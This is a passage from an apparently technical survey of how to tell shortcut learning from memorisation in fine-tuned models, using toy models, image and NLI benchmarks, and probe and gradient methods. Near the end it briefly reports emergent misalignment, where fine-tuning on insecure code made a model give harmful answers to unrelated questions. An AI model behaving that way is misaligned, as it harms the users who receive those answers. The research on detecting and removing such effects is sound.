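Even when a reliable rule defines the groups, a low loss can have more than one cause. On a training counterexample, the model may have memorised the answer without learning the task. On a shortcut example, the shortcut and the task rule give the same label, so the loss is low whichever the model uses. Other measurements can distinguish these cases, but most require the researcher to know the shortcut.

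### Memorised counterexamples

Real examples contain details that no other example shares, such as a particular combination of names. The two-weight model can represent these by giving each training example i a private coordinate, which has size M on that example and is zero on every other. Let wᵢ be the model's weight on this coordinate, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. Then

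margin on training counterexample i = u − Bv + Mwᵢ

margin on a new counterexample = u − Bv

Raising wᵢ lowers the loss on example i and does not directly affect any other example. The training loss on counterexamples can therefore approach zero while u − Bv is still negative, so the model gets every new counterexample wrong.

The table shows what happens with B = 2, p = 0.95, M = 20 and 1,000 training examples.

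| Step | Loss on training shortcut examples | Loss on training counterexamples | Loss on new counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 1.387 | 1.541 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.597 | 1.508 |
| 22 | 0.012 | 0.144 | 1.444 |

The first two loss columns look like those of a successful run. The model classifies the training counterexamples correctly after 6 steps, compared with 22 steps without private coordinates. But the loss on new counterexamples hardly falls. The shortcut weight is also higher at step 22 than in the earlier version (1.29 versus 0.945), because counterexamples push it down less once they are well fitted.

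Longer training wouldn't fix this. The max-margin classifier, which the model approaches with unlimited training, gets new counterexamples wrong when M is 20 and right only when M is below about 17. Testing on new shortcut-free examples wouldn't reveal the problem, since their loss at step 22 is only 0.22.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for linear models. The inputs, like those in Puli and colleagues' experiment, combine the task and shortcut features with random noise particular to each example. Training accuracy approaches 100% with or without the noise, but enough noise makes the model's predictions on new examples follow the shortcut instead of the task feature. The proof assumes a very large training set, almost no penalty on large weights and a shortcut strong enough for gradient descent to learn it first.

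Memorisation doesn't always have this effect. In a separate regression task with noisy targets, Bayat and colleagues trained models until the training loss was below 0.000001. When the example-specific features were small, the model learned the true function and used those features only to fit the leftover noise. It learned the function only partly when the features were ten times as large. The training loss was near zero in both cases, so the difference appeared only on new inputs.

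### Why a model might memorise the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained models of different sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds, giving the rare groups extra weight, and measured each model's error on the group where it did worst.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error (%) | Worst-group test error (%) |
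|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA | Large networks | 0 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds | Large models | 0 | 42.4 at best |

The models that fitted the rare groups perfectly in training did worse on new examples from those groups. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut feature with noise in simulated data, larger models no longer did worse. This suggests that the shortcut, not model size alone, causes the failure.

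Their explanation is that a model has to memorise whatever its main rule gets wrong. Suppose the shortcut gets 50 of 1,000 training examples wrong and the noisy task feature gets 100 wrong. A model that follows the shortcut has half as many examples to memorise. For a linear model, memorising more examples takes larger weights, and gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data.

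Removing common examples changes this balance. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on only 3.4% of CelebA, with equal numbers from each group, its worst-group test error was 15.1%.

The explanation may apply only partly to MNLI. A model that has learned entailment would still have to memorise wrong or disputed labels, which could somewhat favour a cue that matches the labels more consistently. But fewer than 1% of the training pairs have complete word overlap, so using the overlap rule instead of the task rule on those pairs would reduce memorisation only slightly.

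### Signs of memorisation in fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues fully fine-tuned BERT for ten epochs on MNLI and FEVER. Accuracy on the challenge sets eventually stopped rising and in some cases fell. They attribute this to the model memorising its training data.

As with the plateau that Tu and colleagues saw, growing confidence could explain the falling training loss equally well, but it doesn't easily explain a fall in challenge accuracy. The most direct check would be to measure the loss on MNLI counterexamples held out of training. If that loss kept falling along with the training loss, the model would still be learning something that applies to new counterexamples.

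The average loss on ordinary development data is a poor substitute for a test such as HANS. When Lee and colleagues trained an adapter, this loss rose after about 100,000 steps while accuracy on HANS was still improving. They interpret the rise as overfitting.

An experiment in *TRAP* (2026), which studies how language models memorise private information, suggests a control. In a training set of 2,000 examples, 1–10% ask for an applicant's favourite number. The answer is a random four-digit number that appears nowhere in the text, so a model can fit these examples only by memorising them. *TRAP* interprets its fine-tuning results as evidence that models first learn what many examples share and later fit what is specific to each.

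A researcher could add a similar group to MNLI by relabelling about 300 complete-overlap entailment pairs as "neutral". These pairs would contradict the overlap rule, but no task rule would explain their labels. If the loss on real counterexamples fell much earlier than the loss on the relabelled pairs, memorisation would be a less likely explanation for the early fall. The comparison isn't exact, because the relabelled pairs also contradict the task rule and may take longer to memorise than correctly labelled pairs.

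Another approach is to look for memorisation inside the network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) removes channels from a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds and measures each group's training accuracy before and after. It reports "critical neurons" that matter for the rare groups. But removing a channel that detects birds could also lower training accuracy on those groups. Repeating the measurement on held-out images would help distinguish memorisation from bird detection, since removing a channel that stores particular training images should affect held-out accuracy much less.

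### Two explanations for a low loss on shortcut examples

In the two-weight model, a shortcut example has a margin of u + Bv. All combinations of u and Bv that add up to 4 therefore give the same loss, and their losses differ only when the cue changes.

| Task contribution (u) | Shortcut contribution (Bv) | Loss on the original example | Loss with the cue removed | Loss with the cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
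| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 4.02 |

Real networks often resemble the middle row. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

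| Background matched the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Worst-group accuracy, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% of the time | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The last network never trained on a counterexample. It did badly when the background was misleading, but it could recognise the birds when the background gave no information. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's scores for a Waterbirds image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the two-weight model.

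Their remedy is to freeze the whole network except the output layer and train a new output layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. In the two-weight model, this would amount to choosing new values of u and v without changing the coordinates. The method greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
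| Waterbirds | background | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| MNLI | negation | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 |

These networks therefore already contained much of the information they needed. Some of it may have come from pre-training. A researcher could check this by adding the same kind of output layer to the model as it was before fine-tuning.

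Networks can also learn usable features without pre-training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images whose top half was an easy digit and whose bottom half showed the object to classify. When the digit always matched the label in training, accuracy was 0% on images where the digit and object conflicted. A new output layer could still identify the object accurately if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

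Retraining the output layer has limits. The gain on MNLI was smaller than on the image datasets, and a method that trains the whole model with group labels reached 77.7%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that the retrained models were still susceptible to shortcuts in medical data.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give a possible reason. They trained some blocks of an image network on clean data and others on data with a shortcut, then measured how much each block contributed to the errors. The damage was spread across the network, with early layers mainly encoding the shortcut and deeper ones mainly losing features needed for the task. A new output layer can't use information that the layers below it have lost.

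Language models can also hold both kinds of response at once. When Sun and Troitskii deleted the smallest components of a fine-tuning update, the gap between groups on MNLI shrank by 23–45% with little loss of accuracy. When a planted marker was the only thing to learn from fine-tuning, deleting components returned the model towards its original state, without this selective effect.

Measuring the contributions of the shortcut and the intended feature separately during training shows which one lowers the loss first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* records a ResNet-50's scores for the whole image, the bird and the background in training images of landbirds on land. The background's scores levelled off much sooner than the bird's. Unlike the whole-image loss alone, this difference supports the explanation that the loss on these images fell early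 because the model used the background as a shortcut.

### Held-out counterexamples

A researcher can separate task learning from memorisation by computing snapshot loss on counterexamples the model has never trained on. The ordinary MNLI development set is too small for this. If complete-overlap counterexamples are as common there as in the training set, its 9,815 pairs include only about seven.

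One solution is to divide the 295 training counterexamples into five groups of 59 and fine-tune the model five times, leaving out a different group each time. Each counterexample then has five losses, four from models trained on it and one from a model that wasn't. Pairs with the same premise should stay in the same group, because training on a premise may lower the loss on a held-out pair that shares it.

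Average held-out loss minus average training loss estimates how much of the model's fit is specific to the training examples. The difference for shortcut examples serves as a baseline, because a model is normally somewhat less confident on new data. If the difference is 0.1 for shortcut examples and 1.2 for counterexamples, the model has fitted the counterexamples largely by memorising them.

Bayat and colleagues used a related score, which measures how much the probability of an example's correct label changes when that example is included in the training set. Computing it exactly would require one training run per example, so they used an approximation. On Waterbirds, scores were higher for examples from the rare groups, which suggests that the model memorised those more.

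A model with low loss on held-out counterexamples may still be using another shortcut that works on those examples too, such as the negation cue in MNLI.

### Changing the cue in the same example

If changing only the cue raises the loss on a shortcut example, the model was using the cue. The test should use held-out examples, because the model may still recognise an edited training example from its other unique details.

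*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* derives how large the effect should be. The log-odds of a prediction is ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of one of two labels. If the model has matched the probabilities in its training data exactly, and if the cue is otherwise unrelated to the relevant content once the label is fixed, then changing the cue from s′ to s changes the log-odds by

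λ(s) − λ(s′), where λ(s) = ln[share of label-1 examples with s / share of label-0 examples with s]

Suppose 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals in the biased training data for the attorney and paralegal task are men. An ideal learner of that data would lower the log-odds of "attorney" by 5.89 when a biography is changed from a man's to a woman's. A prediction of 98% would fall to 12%, even though the person's work is the same. A smaller shift suggests that the model relies on gender less than the training correlation would justify.

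The calculation requires an edit that changes only the cue, which is much easier to make for a planted number or a pronoun than for word overlap. In the pair about American 11, replacing "got" with "received" makes the overlap complete without changing the answer. Writing "American 11 got a third transmission from the Boston Center controller" instead keeps the overlap but changes the meaning, so the label is no longer "entailment". Both edits are useful, but the model's response to the second also depends on how well it handles word order.

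Removing a cue can introduce a new one. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the top digit in their combined images with a black area, they noted that a network might treat the blank space as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Comparing several ways of removing the cue, including neutral replacements, can show whether the result depends on the edit.

Edits can also distinguish kinds of memorisation. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) fine-tunes OLMo-2 language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights and separates four explanations for a model's answers. The model may have memorised an input with its answer, memorised the exact wording of a prompt, linked certain words to a subject area, or linked a grammatical pattern to a subject area. A model that fails when only the names change has probably memorised specific pairs of inputs and answers. If it handles new names but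 fails on a paraphrase, it may depend on the wording.

### Challenge sets and missing inputs

The examples in a challenge set often differ from the training data in ways unrelated to the shortcut. For instance, the HANS templates include grammatical constructions that are uncommon in MNLI, so a high loss on HANS could come from unfamiliar sentences as well as from the shortcut. The contrast between the two halves of HANS is therefore stronger evidence than a low average score.

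Researchers can also remove the part of the input that the task should require. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about videos. They filtered out questions that the original model could reliably answer without the video. They then fine-tuned the model on SSv2, a dataset of short action clips, and tested it with the full input and with only the text. They also tested it on Perception Test, which has different videos and differently worded questions.

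| Test set | Model | Accuracy with video and text (%) | Accuracy with text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | Original | 49.1 | 19.3 |
| SSv2 | Fine-tuned | 89.6 | 49.8 |
| Perception Test | Original | 61.1 | 21.3 |
| Perception Test | Fine-tuned | 61.1 | 38.3 |

On Perception Test, text-only accuracy rose by 17.0 points while full accuracy didn't change. On SSv2, the rise in text-only accuracy was visible after the first epoch and with as few as 1,000 training examples. All seven models in the study gained at least 20 points on this measure.

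Shin and colleagues conclude that the text shortcut replaced some of the model's use of the video on Perception Test. The table alone doesn't prove this, because the model might use the video as before and merely be able to answer more of the same questions without it. In a more informative second experiment, they blocked changes to the model along the internal directions that text-only inputs occupy, and accuracy on Perception Test then rose above that of the original model. This suggests that learning the text cues during ordinary fine-tuning kept the model from learning as much from the video as it could have.

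For entailment, the equivalent test is to delete the premise. This can show that a model relies on words such as "never" in the hypothesis, but not that it relies on word overlap, which exists only when both sentences are present. Shuffling the words within each sentence preserves the overlap but destroys most of the grammar. If the loss on shortcut examples stays low after shuffling, the model doesn't need word order to fit them.

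### Probes

A probe can find the shortcut, the task feature or both inside a model without showing that the model uses either one. Singh tried to measure use by training two linear probes on each layer, one for the label and one for the shortcut, and calculating the cosine of the angle between their directions:

overlap = |cos(task direction, shortcut direction)|

The value is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. The idea is that a shortcut has more influence on the answer when its direction is close to the one that separates the labels.

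Singh fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B on film reviews with two planted shortcuts. In one, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, each review began with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", depending on its label. With 99% of the training reviews altered, capitalisation gave overlaps of 0.23 for Gemma and 0.28 for Llama at the end of training. The speaker tag gave overlaps below 0.01, although a probe could easily read it from the models.

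Capitalisation also reduced accuracy more, which supports the measure. In a set of smaller runs, accuracy on unaltered reviews was 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma after training with 99% capitalisation, compared with more than 91% without it. But Llama's accuracy was about 30 points lower on reviews without the speaker label than on reviews with it, twice the corresponding gap for word overlap on MNLI. A near-zero overlap therefore doesn't rule out heavy reliance on a shortcut.

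The measurements are also uncertain. Each experiment used one random seed, and the film-review probes had only 100 examples in a space with more than a thousand dimensions. When Singh then trained the models with a penalty on the overlap, accuracy without the shortcut rose by exactly 10.0 points in all four combinations of model and dataset where the penalty helped. Four identical gains are unlikely by chance, so this result especially needs replication.

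### Gradient scores

The gradient of an example shows how training on it would change the model. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, argue that this can identify shortcut examples when loss can't, since shortcut examples lower the loss efficiently. For each example, they calculate

A = cosine between its gradient and the average gradient on a validation set

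R = share of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer, not the reasoning before it

score = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

An example scores highly if it pushes the model in a direction that doesn't help on the validation set, or if it mainly teaches the final answer. With A = 0.1 and R = 0.8, the score is 0.5, and the method reduces the example's weight in training to 22%.

The two-weight model shows why A could work. Suppose the validation set contains equal numbers of shortcut examples and counterexamples, with B = 2. Before training, A is 0.45 for both groups. After one step, the model relies on the shortcut, and A is −0.52 for shortcut examples and 0.99 for counterexamples. A therefore separates the groups only once the model has begun to learn the shortcut. For a classifier that gives no reasoning, R is always 1, so it adds no information.

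The method mainly needs a validation set that follows the true rule, which is hard to build without some idea of the shortcut. Cao and colleagues tested it on synthetic tasks using a model with only 3.2 million weights. They also labelled 70% of the training data by the shortcut rule, even where it was wrong. In one task, the true rule is whether two numbers add up to at least 10, while the shortcut checks whether the first is at least 5. The shortcut therefore labels the pair 6 and 1 "yes", although the sum is 7. A low value of A could reflect a wrong label like this one, so the method may work less well on natural shortcut examples, whose labels are usually correct.

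### Reading the measurements together

The table combines training loss, held-out loss and a test that reverses the cue in held-out shortcut examples while leaving their correct labels unchanged.

| Training loss, shortcut examples | Training loss, counterexamples | Held-out loss, shortcut examples | Held-out loss, counterexamples | Loss with the cue reversed | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
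| Low | High | Low | High | High | The model relies on the shortcut and hasn't fitted the counterexamples. |
| Low | Low | Low | High | High | The model relies on the shortcut and has memorised the training counterexamples. |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | The model has learned the task or another cue that works in both groups. |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | High | The counterexamples may contain a second cue, or the edit may have changed more than the shortcut. |
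| Low | High | Low | High | Low | The counterexamples may be hard or mislabelled; there is little sign of the shortcut. |
| Low | Low | High | High | High | The model has memorised both groups and learned little that carries over to new examples. |

A model trained on balanced data, where the cue doesn't predict the label, can set the threshold for "low". Intermediate values are common because a model can use both features, so it also helps to report how far the log-odds move when the cue changes. In the two-weight model, this shift is 2Bv, which measures the shortcut's influence even when the model gets both versions of an example right.

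None of these comparisons can rule out a shortcut that nobody has thought of. If an unknown cue is equally useful in both groups, the model will produce the pattern in the third row without having learned the task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code also leads it to give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Researchers discovered this unexpectedly. The study's method needs no labels for the unwanted pattern, and in a model with 32 billion weights it removed all the misalignment while keeping 98% of the performance on the coding task. But measuring this required a test for misalignment, which researchers could build only once they knew about the problem.

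A coincidence in one dataset may be absent from another, so testing on data from a different source can suggest that a model has learned a shortcut, though it doesn't identify the cue. Fine-tuning raised the video model's full-input accuracy by 40.5 points on SSv2 but not at all on Perception Test. That difference would have been a reason to look for a shortcut even if nobody had tested the model without the video.
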